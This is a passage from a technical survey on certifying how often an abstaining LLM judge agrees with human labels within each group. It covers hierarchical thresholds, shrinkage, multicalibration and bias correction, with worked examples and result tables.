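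*HyPAC* (2026) uses similar weights to certify two thresholds, which divide annotation work among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and people. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) also sends the cases a model is least certain about to experts, but its guarantee limits the error rate of the whole finished dataset, including the expert labels. If the model labels 40% of the data and the experts make no mistakes, a 10% limit on the whole dataset allows 25% errors among the model's own labels. A user who needs 90% agreement on the judge's own verdicts should check which cases the guarantee averages over.

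### Methods that estimate averages

Much of the 2025 and 2026 work on allocating labels estimates an average score or a judge's quality but does not certify a threshold. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a sample-size formula for estimating the average human rating. If judge scores explain 70% of the variance in human ratings, 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 judge ratings give as precise an estimate as 200 human ratings alone.

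Kim also allocates more human ratings to groups where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. This saves up to 12.9% of the ratings compared with sampling all groups at the same rate when the judge's reliability differs greatly between two groups, but barely 2% when the difference is moderate. In one example with 500 cases in each of two groups, the best plan assigns 33 ratings to the group where the judge is more reliable and 61 to the other. Certifying 90% agreement in both groups takes at least 29 accepted cases in each, even with no disagreements, so the judge could abstain on at most four of the 33 rated cases.

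A small pilot can also mislead. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of choosing cases and recommends a simple one as a starting point: grouping the cases by judge score, labeling the same share of each group, and taking a weighted average of the human labels. Further correcting the estimate with the judge's scores reduced the squared error by only 1–5% in the main tests. Using a pilot to set the number of labels per group improved the estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but nominal 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. Labeling fewer of the cases with confident scores sometimes increased the error, because people's answers varied more on those cases than the scores suggested.

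*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates what share of a model's answers people would call correct. It adjusts the judge's figure for how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. In one example, about 200 human labels give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. The paper's adaptive version starts with a pilot of, for instance, ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then divides the remaining labels unequally between the two types. Reusing those labels to set a judge's threshold would be a mistake because the sample no longer has the natural mix of correct and incorrect answers, so its disagreement rate can be too high or too low.

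The same caution applies to methods that select informative cases to measure how closely a judge's scores match human scores. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) derives a bound on the number of labels needed to estimate the intraclass correlation between the two, and its sampling methods improve the precision of that estimate by up to 41% over random sampling. *Metric Match* (2026) uses scores from several models to choose which texts people should label. These methods can help a developer decide which judge to use in a language, but the binomial test for that judge's threshold then needs a fresh random sample from the same language.

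## Sharing labels through a hierarchy of groups

With 20 groups and α = δ = 0.1, a group needs at least 51 accepted calibration cases before its own threshold can pass the test. A language with 30 labels therefore gets no automated verdicts. If its labels are pooled with those of other languages, a shared threshold can pass, but the guarantee then covers only the average across those languages. As a compromise, Salem and colleagues propose that each group use its own threshold where it has one and fall back on a broader group otherwise. They tested this on models that answer multiple-choice questions, not on judges, but the same steps apply to any model with a confidence score.

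### The procedure

For an abstaining judge, the method works as follows.

1. Arrange the groups in a tree, with all cases at the root, languages below it and perhaps subjects within each language. Drop every node with fewer than 30 labelled cases.
2. Divide δ by the number of nodes that remain.
3. In each leaf (a group with no smaller groups inside it), choose the loosest threshold whose upper bound on disagreement is at most α. If no threshold passes, leave the node uncertified.
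4. Move up one level. Remove from the parent's calibration set every case that a deeper node would accept, and choose the parent's threshold on the leftover cases.
5. Continue to the root.
6. For a new case, start at its leaf and move up. Give a verdict at the first certified node whose threshold the case reaches, and abstain if there is none.

Step 4 is needed because a parent decides only the cases its descendants passed up to it, which are usually harder than average. Calibrating the parent on all of its cases would make its threshold look safer than it is in use. Step 3 also needs the original procedure's fixed testing order, which Salem and colleagues omit.

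The leftover cases create a statistical problem, which the paper handles in two ways. The split version divides the labels among the levels of the tree. The thresholds that determine a parent's leftovers then come from labels other than the parent's own, so the leftovers are a fresh sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among accepted cases is at most α at every node simultaneously.

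The in-sample version, which produced the main results, uses every label at every level. The same cases then determine both the leaf thresholds and the parent's leftovers, so the binomial bound no longer applies exactly. Salem and colleagues add a slack term ε, the probability that the decision on a new case would change if that case had been in the calibration set. The total failure probability is then at most δ + (number of nodes) × ε.

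They estimated ε by leaving out one calibration case at a time. It averaged less than 0.5%, which adds up to less than 2.5 percentage points in a tree with five nodes. The largest value was about 34%, at which the bound exceeds 100%. They say the slack at a node is actually ε divided by the share of all cases that the node accepts, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups. For example, an ε of 0.5% becomes 10 percentage points at a node that accepts 5% of cases.

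In a shallow tree, the split version answered only 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points fewer questions than the in-sample version across 200 random splits. In simulations with three levels, the difference rose to about 14 points.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

The main experiment used 1,172 school science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark. In each of 500 trials, the researchers calibrated on a random half and tested on the other half, with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. The benchmark has no subject labels, so they divided the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's confidence.

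| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate without abstention | 12.6% | 17.6% | 22.3% |
| Questions answered, single threshold | 84.9% | 69.5% | 29.4% |
| Questions answered, hierarchy | 47.8% | 47.5% | 8.4% |
| Error rate, single threshold | 7.0% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Error rate, hierarchy | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Trials over the 10% limit, single threshold | 11.0% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
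| Trials over the 10% limit, hierarchy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The hierarchy removed all violations for Qwen and Llama, but it lowered the share of questions answered by 37 percentage points for Qwen and 22 for Llama. The correction for five nodes accounts for about 11 of Qwen's 37 points, and Salem and colleagues attribute the rest to calibrating on leftover data. The choice of groups probably contributes too, because when the groups are bands of confidence, the most confident answers can no longer make up for errors in the middle band.

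The single threshold exceeded the limit about twice as often as δ = 0.05 allows. A loose bound from having only 586 calibration questions, which Salem and colleagues blame, would make a model abstain more often rather than exceed the limit more often. Two more likely causes are the unordered search over thresholds and the test's split of the questions into halves. When the calibration half happens to contain few errors, the other half contains more than usual.

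The violation rates in the table cover all answered questions together. The paper also reports a worst-group excess of zero for the hierarchy, but this figure seems to be calculated with the whole benchmark as one group. Without abstention, Qwen's reported worst-group excess is 2.6 points, exactly its overall excess over 10%, even though its excess must have been larger on the hard questions. In a separate check by difficulty, the worst group exceeded the limit in 1.0% of trials for Qwen, 2.2% for Llama and 2.4% for Gemma.

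That check also compared the hierarchy with a single threshold set to answer the same number of questions. The single threshold did about equally well, with rates of 1.0%, 2.0% and 2.4%. At the threshold's usual, looser setting, the worst group exceeded the limit in 70–96% of trials across the settings tested, so most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. Similar results are expected here because a hierarchy built on confidence bands accepts almost the same questions as a strict threshold. The comparison could turn out differently if the groups were languages or subjects.

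The hierarchy's advantage is that it finds a safe acceptance rate automatically. In the comparison, the researchers had to specify how many questions the judge would answer under the single threshold.

The 47% violation rate mentioned earlier was Qwen's result with a single threshold when the test contained more hard questions; the rate was 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty band, without any hierarchy, reduced the rate to 0% for Qwen and Llama and 11% for Gemma. Separate thresholds also failed less often when another model's confidence defined the difficulty, in 2–7% of trials compared with 31–39% for the single threshold.

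On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Qwen and Gemma were wrong more than 56% of the time and answered almost no questions under any method. Llama answered 9.1% of questions with a single threshold and 2.7% with the hierarchy, and its worst group still exceeded the limit by 1.4 points on average. In this larger tree, dropping the correction for the number of nodes raised violations from 0.6% to 14.0%.

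Noisy labels caused more abstention. When the researchers flipped 5% of the calibration labels, the share of questions Qwen answered under a single threshold fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and when they flipped 10%, it fell to 8.5%. Human preferences are at least this noisy, so a judge would probably lose a similar share of its answers even before any division into groups.

### When borrowed labels help

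Salem and colleagues also tested how much labels from another source help by calibrating Llama for ARC Challenge with varying numbers of ARC labels, either alone or pooled with MMLU-Pro labels. The table gives the share of ARC questions that Llama answered.

| ARC labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC labels only | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 70.4% |
| Pooled with MMLU-Pro | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 41.7% |

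Pooling helped while ARC labels were scarce but did harm by the time there were 100, because the harder MMLU-Pro questions kept the threshold too strict, which is an error on the safe side. In the opposite direction, a threshold calibrated on easy questions gave Qwen an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones, with difficulty again defined by another model. The pooled certificate does not show whether the threshold is too strict or too lenient.

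### What the parent's certificate covers

The theorem limits the error rate among the cases that each node accepts. It does not limit a leaf's overall error rate, because the parent accepts some of the leaf's cases, and the limit there applies only to the average over all the cases passed up to the parent that it accepts.

Suppose a tree has two leaves, Hindi and Bengali, under one parent, and α = 0.10. The invented counts below show accepted verdicts after deployment, with disagreements in brackets.

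| | Accepted at the leaf | Accepted at the parent | Total | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 600 (30) | 500 (25) | 1,100 (55) | 5.0% |
| Bengali | 100 (8) | 100 (30) | 200 (38) | 19.0% |
| Both | 700 (38) | 600 (55) | 1,300 (93) | 7.2% |

All three nodes meet the limit: disagreement is 5% at the Hindi leaf, 8% at the Bengali leaf and 9.2% at the parent. Yet the judge disagrees with people on 19% of its Bengali verdicts. The theorem would allow even 35%. If s is the share of a leaf's verdicts that the leaf itself accepts, and w is the leaf's share of the parent's verdicts, the leaf's total disagreement can reach

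s × α + (1 − s) × min(1, α / w).

For Bengali, s is one half and w is one sixth, which gives 5% + 30%.

This gap would close if labels were plentiful. Each leaf's threshold could then be lowered until disagreement among its accepted cases reached 10%. Any further batch of its cases would have more than 10% disagreement, because otherwise it would already have been accepted. The leftovers from every leaf would therefore have too much disagreement to be certified at the parent. In the example, Hindi has leftovers with low disagreement only because a shortage of labels kept its threshold too strict.

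The gap is therefore widest when labels are scarce, which is when a user needs the fallback. Suppose ten languages each have 40 labelled cases that the judge accepts, with δ = 0.1. The tree has 11 nodes, so a leaf needs at least 45 accepted cases to pass, and no language has enough. All 400 cases go to the root, which passes with up to 25 disagreements. If the judge disagrees with people on 2% of cases in nine languages and 35% in Bengali, the root passes about 86% of the time. Its certificate is correct, because the average disagreement rate is 5.3%, but Bengali gets only the original guarantee on the average.

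A user can prevent this by testing the total for each leaf. After setting all the thresholds, the user draws fresh labels from each leaf, counts every case that the judge accepts at any node, and applies the binomial bound with δ divided among the leaves. A leaf that fails loses the fallback and keeps only its own threshold, if it has one. The threshold-setting and testing stages need to share δ. The test restores a guarantee for each original group, but a leaf with 15 labels still cannot pass.

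Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, bound each group's total error directly, for prediction sets. Their tree works from the root down. A group inherits its parent's rule unless its own labelled cases show that its own rule is better by more than

18 × √((4 ln G + ln(8/δ)) / n),

where G is the number of groups and n is the number of labelled cases in the group. The error rate in every group is then at most its own target plus a slack that shrinks with the square root of n. This is a finite-sample guarantee for each original group, but a very loose one. With 20 groups and δ = 0.1, the margin stays above 100% until a group has about 5,300 labels, so until then every group simply inherits the root's rule. Adapting the tree to a judge would also require care, because the error rate here is a share of all cases in the group, not of accepted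 verdicts.

### Grouping by similar scores

A tree based on language families or subject areas may put unlike groups together. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) formed the clusters from the data instead. They studied image classifiers that return a set of possible labels, and wanted the set to include the right label 90% of the time for every class. With one threshold for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the sets included the right label 89.8% of the time on average, but 99.2% of the time for flamingos and only 50.8% for water jugs.

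Their method divides the calibration labels into two parts. It uses the first part to compute several quantiles of each class's scores and cluster classes with similar quantiles. It uses the second part to set one threshold per cluster. Classes with too few examples to place in a cluster get the threshold for all classes combined.

The table shows results on ImageNet. The gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, and the size is the average number of labels in a set.

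| Labels per class | Gap, one threshold | Gap, one per class | Gap, clusters | Size, one per class | Size, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 354 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 23 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

Clustering helped most when there were 20 to 50 labels per class. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold for all classes when most have fewer than about ten labels, and a separate threshold for each class once the rarest has about 100. These numbers don't transfer directly to judges, because the method controls coverage only on average over calibration sets and has no failure probability δ.

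The guarantee holds for each cluster, but it holds for each class only if all classes in a cluster have the same distribution of scores. If the distributions differ by at most ε, measured as the largest gap between their cumulative curves, each class has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. But ε is hard to estimate for small groups. With 20 labels, the observed curve is typically about 0.19 away from the true one, so a user could not tell a harmless ε of 0.02 from a harmful one of 0.2.

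For an abstaining judge, the loss would be larger still, because the disagreement rate is calculated only over accepted verdicts. If the judge accepts a fifth of cases in each of two languages, and the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong differs by 2 percentage points, the disagreement rates differ by 10 points.

Using the threshold for all classes combined for rare classes is also risky for a judge, since that threshold guarantees only an average. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which sets separate thresholds for disjoint groups, instead gives a group with no calibration cases the most cautious threshold available, which for a judge means abstaining.

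### Pulling thresholds towards a common value

The compromise Rafe and Das tried gives a group's own threshold a weight of n / (n + 50). This is a form of shrinkage, which pulls small groups furthest towards the common threshold. *SKILL.nb* (2026), which describes a system for AI agents, uses the same kind of weight to decide when an agent may act. Neither paper claims a finite-sample guarantee for the shrunken thresholds.

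The earlier three-language example shows why. The common threshold was 0.85. Spanish passed at 0.90 but failed at 0.85, and Bengali failed at every threshold. With 300 labels per language, each language's own threshold gets a weight of 0.857, so the Spanish threshold becomes 0.893, which is lower than any at which Spanish passed. If Bengali's missing threshold counts as 1, its new threshold is 0.979, and the judge starts giving verdicts in a language where it never passed a test.

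A shrunken threshold can still guarantee a minimum average coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) blends the threshold for each class with the one for all classes. The blend lies between the two, so whenever it leaves out the right label, at least one of the original thresholds would have done so too. Each original threshold leaves out the right label at most a fraction α of the time, so the blend does so at most 2α of the time. Average coverage is therefore at least 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target. In the paper's experiments, average coverage stayed close to 90%, but the paper also constructs an example where it falls to 81%.

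Combining separate thresholds with a common one can make the sets much smaller. On photographs of 1,081 plant species, separate thresholds produced sets averaging 780 species, too many for a user to check. Giving the common threshold a weight of 1% reduced the average to 7.6. With the common threshold alone, sets averaged 1.57 species, but 421 species had coverage below 50%.

Whether shrinkage helps a group depends on how unusual the group is. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that replacing a group's estimate with a fixed common value reduces its expected squared error only if the distance between the group's true value and the common value is smaller than the standard error of the group's own estimate. For a disagreement rate of 10% measured on 20 cases, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points. Pooling would improve the estimate for a group within about that distance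 of the common rate, but worsen it for a group like Bengali, which most needs protection.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas* (Bersson and Hoff, 2022) found the same pattern in prediction intervals for surveys with few respondents per area. Standard shrinkage intervals reach their target coverage on average across areas, but coverage falls towards zero the further an area's mean is from the common mean.

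To fix this, they use data from other areas to shape the score that ranks possible values, but only the area's own data to set the cut-off. If the model of how areas resemble each other is wrong, the intervals get wider, but every area keeps its coverage guarantee.

A developer could do the same with a judge by training its confidence measure on labels from other languages and then running the threshold procedure on Bengali labels alone. The shared part could be a statistical model like the one in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which corrects a judge's scores on several rubrics, or sets of grading criteria. Five human scores are too few to fit a correction for one rubric, so the model pulls each correction towards the average across rubrics. The model can also reveal that the judge's scores on a rubric have almost no relation to human scores, in which case the remedy is to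 change the judge's prompt.

Better confidence scores reduce the number of labels a group needs, because fewer of its accepted verdicts are wrong. But even with a perfect confidence measure, a group needs at least 22 accepted cases of its own at α = δ = 0.1.

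## Multicalibrated confidence for overlapping groups

Multicalibration corrects a judge's confidence so that 90% confidence means about 90% agreement in every language, subject and answer length. A developer can then use one threshold for all these groups, even when they overlap.

### Cases that belong to several groups

Mondrian calibration assigns each case to exactly one group, but a case can be Bengali, medical and long at once. Crossing ten languages, five subjects and three lengths makes the groups disjoint again, but produces 150 of them. At α = δ = 0.1, certifying them all takes at least 70 accepted cases per group, or 10,500 in total, even if the judge never disagrees with people. The same attributes make only 18 overlapping groups, which need at least 50 accepted cases each. Every case counts towards its language, its subject and its length, so 500 accepted cases could be enough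 if they are spread evenly.

These 18 guarantees are weaker than the 150. If Bengali medical cases make up a tenth of the accepted verdicts in Bengali and a tenth of those in medicine, the judge could be wrong on all of them while both groups still meet a 90% target. A user who cares about Bengali medicine has to add it to the collection as its own group.

Setting a threshold for each overlapping group and applying the strictest one to each case doesn't solve the problem, because it can raise the disagreement rate within a group. Suppose the judge accepts 100 Bengali cases at the Bengali threshold, with 8 disagreements. If a stricter medical threshold then removes 30 of these cases, none of them disagreements, the Bengali disagreement rate rises from 8% to 11%.

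### Calibration within every group

Confidence is calibrated if, at every level p, the judge agrees with people on a share p of the cases:

P(verdict = human label | confidence = p) = p.

Multicalibration requires the same within every group g of a chosen collection:

P(verdict = human label | confidence = p, case in g) = p.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent a kind of discrimination. A lender could predict that everyone in a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they hurt the members who would repay. Multicalibration protects those members if a rule in the collection can identify them from the available data. The collection can be very large, for instance every combination of four attributes.

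A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that each group's average confidence match its average agreement. It can't guarantee agreement above a confidence threshold, because the judge could be overconfident about its most confident verdicts and underconfident about the rest.

Multicalibrated scores can still be uninformative. If the judge agrees with people on 60% of Bengali cases and its confidence doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones, a score of 0.60 for every Bengali case is calibrated. With a threshold of 0.90, the judge would abstain on all of them.

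### The correction algorithm

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) brought the method to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. A slightly simplified version of the basic algorithm works as follows.

1. Round all confidence scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
2. For each group and each value on the grid, take the set S of labelled cases in that group with that score. Calculate the gap Δ, which is the agreement rate in S minus the score.
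3. Find the set with the largest P(S) × Δ², where P(S) is its share of all cases.
4. Add Δ to the score of every case in that set, and round again.
5. Repeat until P(S) × Δ² is below a chosen tolerance for every set.

A new case goes through the same corrections in the same order.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 labelled cases all have a confidence of 0.90, and the judge agrees with people on 900 of them.

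| Group | Cases | Agreements | Agreement rate | Gap Δ | P(S) × Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Bengali | 100 | 70 | 70% | −0.20 | 0.0040 |
| Medical | 120 | 96 | 80% | −0.10 | 0.0012 |

Confidence is perfectly calibrated overall but too high in both groups. The first round lowers the score of all Bengali cases to 0.70.

Twenty of the cases are both Bengali and medical, and the judge was right on 10 of them (50%). Their score is now 0.70, so their product is 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008, the largest remaining. The second round therefore lowers the medical cases at 0.70 to 0.50. This corrects the scores for Bengali medical cases even though the user never named that combination as a group. The other 80 Bengali cases keep a score of 0.70, which is now slightly too low because the judge was right on 60 of them (75%). Correcting one group can introduce errors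 in another, so the algorithm has to keep checking all of them.

The process ends because every shift makes the scores more accurate. Let Y be 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise, and let f be the score. Within the corrected set, the squared error changes from (Y − f)² to

(Y − f − Δ)² = (Y − f)² − 2Δ(Y − f) + Δ².

The average of Y − f in the set is Δ, so the shift lowers the average squared error there by 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². It lowers the average squared error over all cases by P(S) × Δ², the quantity that the algorithm maximises. In the example, this overall error starts at 0.090 and falls to 0.086 after the first round. It can't go below zero, so with a tolerance of 0.0005 there can be at most 180 shifts. Rounding can add a little error back, which Detommaso and colleagues allow for in their bound on the number of rounds.

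### One threshold for every group

If the scores are multicalibrated, agreement among a group's accepted verdicts equals their average confidence. Every accepted verdict has a confidence of at least λ, so the average is at least λ. A user who wants 90% agreement can therefore set λ = 1 − α = 0.90 for all groups.

Real scores are only approximately multicalibrated. Suppose that for every group g, the average of (Y − f) over all cases, counting only those that are in g and accepted, lies between −ε and ε. Dividing by the probability of being in that set gives

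agreement in g ≥ λ − ε / P(case is in g and accepted).

The division makes the guarantee weak for rare groups. In the earlier three-language example, the judge accepted 1,000 of 2,000 cases. With those acceptance rates, a threshold of 0.90 and ε = 0.005, the formula gives the following.

| Language | Accepted, as a share of all cases | Possible shortfall | Guaranteed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
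| English | 40% | 1.3 points | 88.8% |
| Spanish | 7.5% | 6.7 points | 83.3% |
| Bengali | 2.5% | 20 points | 70.0% |

Keeping the Bengali shortfall within 2 points would require an ε of 0.0005.

The worked round shows the same effect. With a tolerance of 0.0005, the algorithm stops after the second shift. The 100 medical cases in other languages still have a score of 0.90, but the judge was right on only 86 of them. Lowering their score would reduce the squared error by just 0.00016, too little to trigger a correction. At a threshold of 0.90, the judge accepts them all, and agreement in medicine is 86%.

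The threshold argument only needs average confidence to match the agreement rate over all cases above λ, not at each level of confidence. Detommaso and colleagues also group cases by threshold in an improved version of the algorithm, which corrects cases with a score of at least p, or at most p, instead of exactly p. If agreement varies smoothly with confidence, perfect multicalibration means the same under either definition. The larger sets also give more reliable estimates of the gap between confidence and agreement.

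### Why the corrections overfit

The algorithm estimates each gap from a sample, and some of its sets are small. The second shift in the example used 20 cases, where an observed agreement rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 points. Each correction also determines which sets the algorithm checks next. Later sets therefore depend on the labels, but ordinary error bounds assume that the user chose the sets in advance.

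Hébert-Johnson and colleagues deal with this dependence by using differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single case can influence the result. They prove that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (ε^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest group's share of all cases and ε is the error allowed relative to each group's size. Adding groups costs little, but small groups and small errors are expensive. With ε and γ both at 5%, the expression exceeds a billion. This is a worst-case bound and real data may need far fewer labels, but it can't certify a judge that has a few thousand.

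Detommaso and colleagues reduce overfitting in practice with three changes besides the larger sets. Each correction fits a smooth two-parameter curve instead of adding a constant. The algorithm stops when a correction no longer reduces the error on separate validation data, or when the next set to correct is too small.

They tested the result on four older language models that answered questions from six datasets. The scores therefore estimated whether an answer was correct, not whether a judge agreed with people. To form groups, they clustered the questions by meaning or asked a model to assign each question to categories. The table shows results on MMLU, a broad exam. The last column averages the squared calibration error over 16 subjects.

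| Method | Uses groups | Squared error of the scores | Calibration error within subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | 0.305 | 0.091 |
| One two-parameter curve for all cases | no | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| Basic multicalibration | yes | 0.252 | 0.041 |
| Improved multicalibration | yes | 0.225 | 0.023 |

The basic algorithm did worse than a single curve fitted to all cases. The improved version beat that curve in all 16 subjects, but the curve alone accounted for about 94% of the improvement within subjects, so a developer should try the curve first. Even the best figure, 0.023, corresponds to a typical gap of 15 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, though sampling noise in the smaller subjects inflates it.

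### Multicalibrating a judge

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to pairwise AI judges. Its method, CaLLM, treats each known bias of a judge as a calibration error in a group. If a judge favours long answers, for example, its confidence is too high in the group where the first answer is longer. The researchers studied three biases: position, length (which they call verbosity) and family, the tendency to favour answers from models related to the judge.

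The main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, which output an estimate of how likely people were to prefer the first answer. CaLLM takes this estimate and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ in meaning and style. A method called MCGrad then uses decision trees to search these inputs for groups where the confidence is wrong. The search doesn't need a list of biases, but the user can supply one.

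The researchers used five sets of comparisons and tested on prompts that had not been used to fit the correction. For each bias, they measured the largest cumulative gap between confidence and the labels over any range of confidence in the worst group, adjusting for noise in small groups. The correction reduced this gap by a median of about 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for family bias. The best of the other methods for reducing bias achieved 36%, 22% and 31%. The table shows the error for length bias and the judge's accuracy.

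| Dataset | Comparisons | Length error, raw | Length error, CaLLM | Length error, groups named | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 22.5% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 63% | 69% |
| Arena conversations | 53,800 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 63% | 68% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 64% | 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 86% | 93% |
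| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 12.3% | 79% | 81% |

The gains were largest where labels were plentiful. On MT-Bench, with 709 comparisons, the length error hardly changed.

Telling CaLLM which cases belonged to which bias group lowered the error in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, and in 10 of 12 with a second judge, Qwen2.5-7B. In theory, CaLLM can correct for a group it isn't told about only if its inputs reveal either which cases belong to the group or how the judge errs on them. When group membership is an input, the only remaining error is the tolerance divided by the probability that a case falls in both the group and the confidence band, as in the formula for abstention. A user who needs the guarantee to cover Bengali therefore needs to supply the language of each case as an input.

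Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. A correction changes a verdict when it moves the probability across 50%. If the new probabilities are calibrated among the changed cases, the new verdict is right more than half the time, so accuracy rises. Some of the gain probably has little to do with bias, because CaLLM learns from thousands of labels and from the content of the answers, so it works partly as a small preference model.

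These experiments score every verdict and set no threshold for abstention. The Arena and PPE prompts come in several languages, but the named groups are position, length and family. The results support using CaLLM to improve confidence scores, but they don't show what agreement an abstaining judge would reach in each language.

The remaining errors also matter more once a judge abstains. The gap might amount to 2.8% of a group's cases, with the judge accepting half the group. If the whole gap falls among the accepted cases, agreement there is 5.6 percentage points below the average confidence. An abstaining judge would also use both ends of CaLLM's scale, choosing the first answer at 0.90 or more and the second at 0.10 or less. Each end has its own tolerance, so the shortfall can be twice as large.

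The researchers found no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of the 14 combinations, and in none when they named the groups. But their criterion for strong evidence corresponds to a p-value of 0.00001, and the uncorrected judge passed the same test in 5 of the 14, including all three biases on MT-Bench. With so few comparisons, a clean result is only weak evidence that the judge is well calibrated.

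*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* acknowledges several limits. Biases that the inputs don't reveal may remain, and the guarantees apply to the whole population of cases, not a finite sample. They are weaker for rare groups, where errors are harder to estimate. The method corrects differences between groups without showing what causes them, and it handles only choices between two answers.

### Groups that improve the scores

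Some groups are worth including even if nobody needs a guarantee for them. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) predicted whether answers from Qwen3-8B were correct. It started with scores already multicalibrated by topic, then looked at the reasoning the model wrote before each answer.

Among computer security questions with a score between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores seemed well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50.0% in the about 34 cases where the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, and 90.6% in the other 53. The average score was about 76% in both groups, so the errors cancelled out. The first group was small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

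To correct such errors, Fedorova and colleagues used ten yes-or-no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Another model, Gemma4-31B, answered the questions for each case, and each question defined a group. The method assumes only that these features correlate with errors in the scores, not that the written reasoning shows how the model really reached its answer.

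| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, topic groups only | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Squared error, topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Calibration error within topics, topic groups only | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Calibration error within topics, topic and reasoning groups | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Adding the reasoning groups reduced squared error by 4.5–15.0%, while calibration within topics stayed about the same. Squared error is the sum of calibration error and the uncertainty left at each score, so the gain came mainly from separating right answers from wrong ones. For an abstaining judge, better separation would let more verdicts reach the same threshold. Many judges also write out their reasoning, so a developer could check, for instance, whether a judge changed its verdict while reasoning.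 However, these experiments tested predictors of correct and unsafe answers, not judges of human preference.

Fedorova and colleagues construct an example in which adding a group worsens the algorithm's final score, because the algorithm always makes the largest correction first. Corrections fitted on one dataset can also fail on another. When the researchers fitted corrections for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, where it answered 21% of questions correctly, and applied them to MMLU, where it answered 83% correctly, the squared error rose from 0.233 to 0.269. In the other 11 transfers between datasets, the corrections lowered the squared error.

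### Certifying the corrected scores

Multicalibration improves the scores, but the guarantee must come from a test on labels that the correction didn't use. Reusing the same labels would make the test results look too good, because the algorithm has already adjusted the scores to fit them.

1. Set aside some of the labelled cases for certification, drawn at random within each group.
2. Fit the corrections on the other cases, including any validation data used to decide when to stop. Then freeze them.
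3. Run the usual threshold procedure on the certification cases with one common threshold, moving to the next threshold down only if every group's upper bound on disagreement is at most α.

All groups then meet the target at once, with a total failure probability of δ. As before, a common threshold needs no correction for the number of groups, even when the groups overlap.

A group like Bengali in the three-language example can still prevent the developer from using one threshold for all groups. Multicalibration reduces this risk by moving unreliable Bengali verdicts below the threshold, so that the judge abstains on them and they no longer count in the test. If too few Bengali cases remain above the threshold to pass the test, the developer can see this from unlabelled cases and decide before step 3 to abstain on all Bengali cases. Thresholds could also vary with a case's groups, but that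 needs a different method.

The test also protects the user if the correction works badly. If the developer had certified the scores from the worked round, the 86% agreement in medicine would have meant 14 disagreements in 100 accepted cases. The upper bound on the disagreement rate would then be about 20%, so the threshold of 0.90 would fail.

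## How finely a guarantee can be divided

A guarantee can hold for any named group with enough labelled cases, but not for each question individually. How finely a user can divide the guarantee depends on how many groups there are, how reliably the user can recognise them, and how much people agree within them.

### Why no guarantee holds at every input

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies prediction intervals, such as a range for how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Intervals that are right for 95% of patients overall could be wrong for every patient under 25. Ideally, they would be right 95% of the time for every combination of age, history and symptoms.

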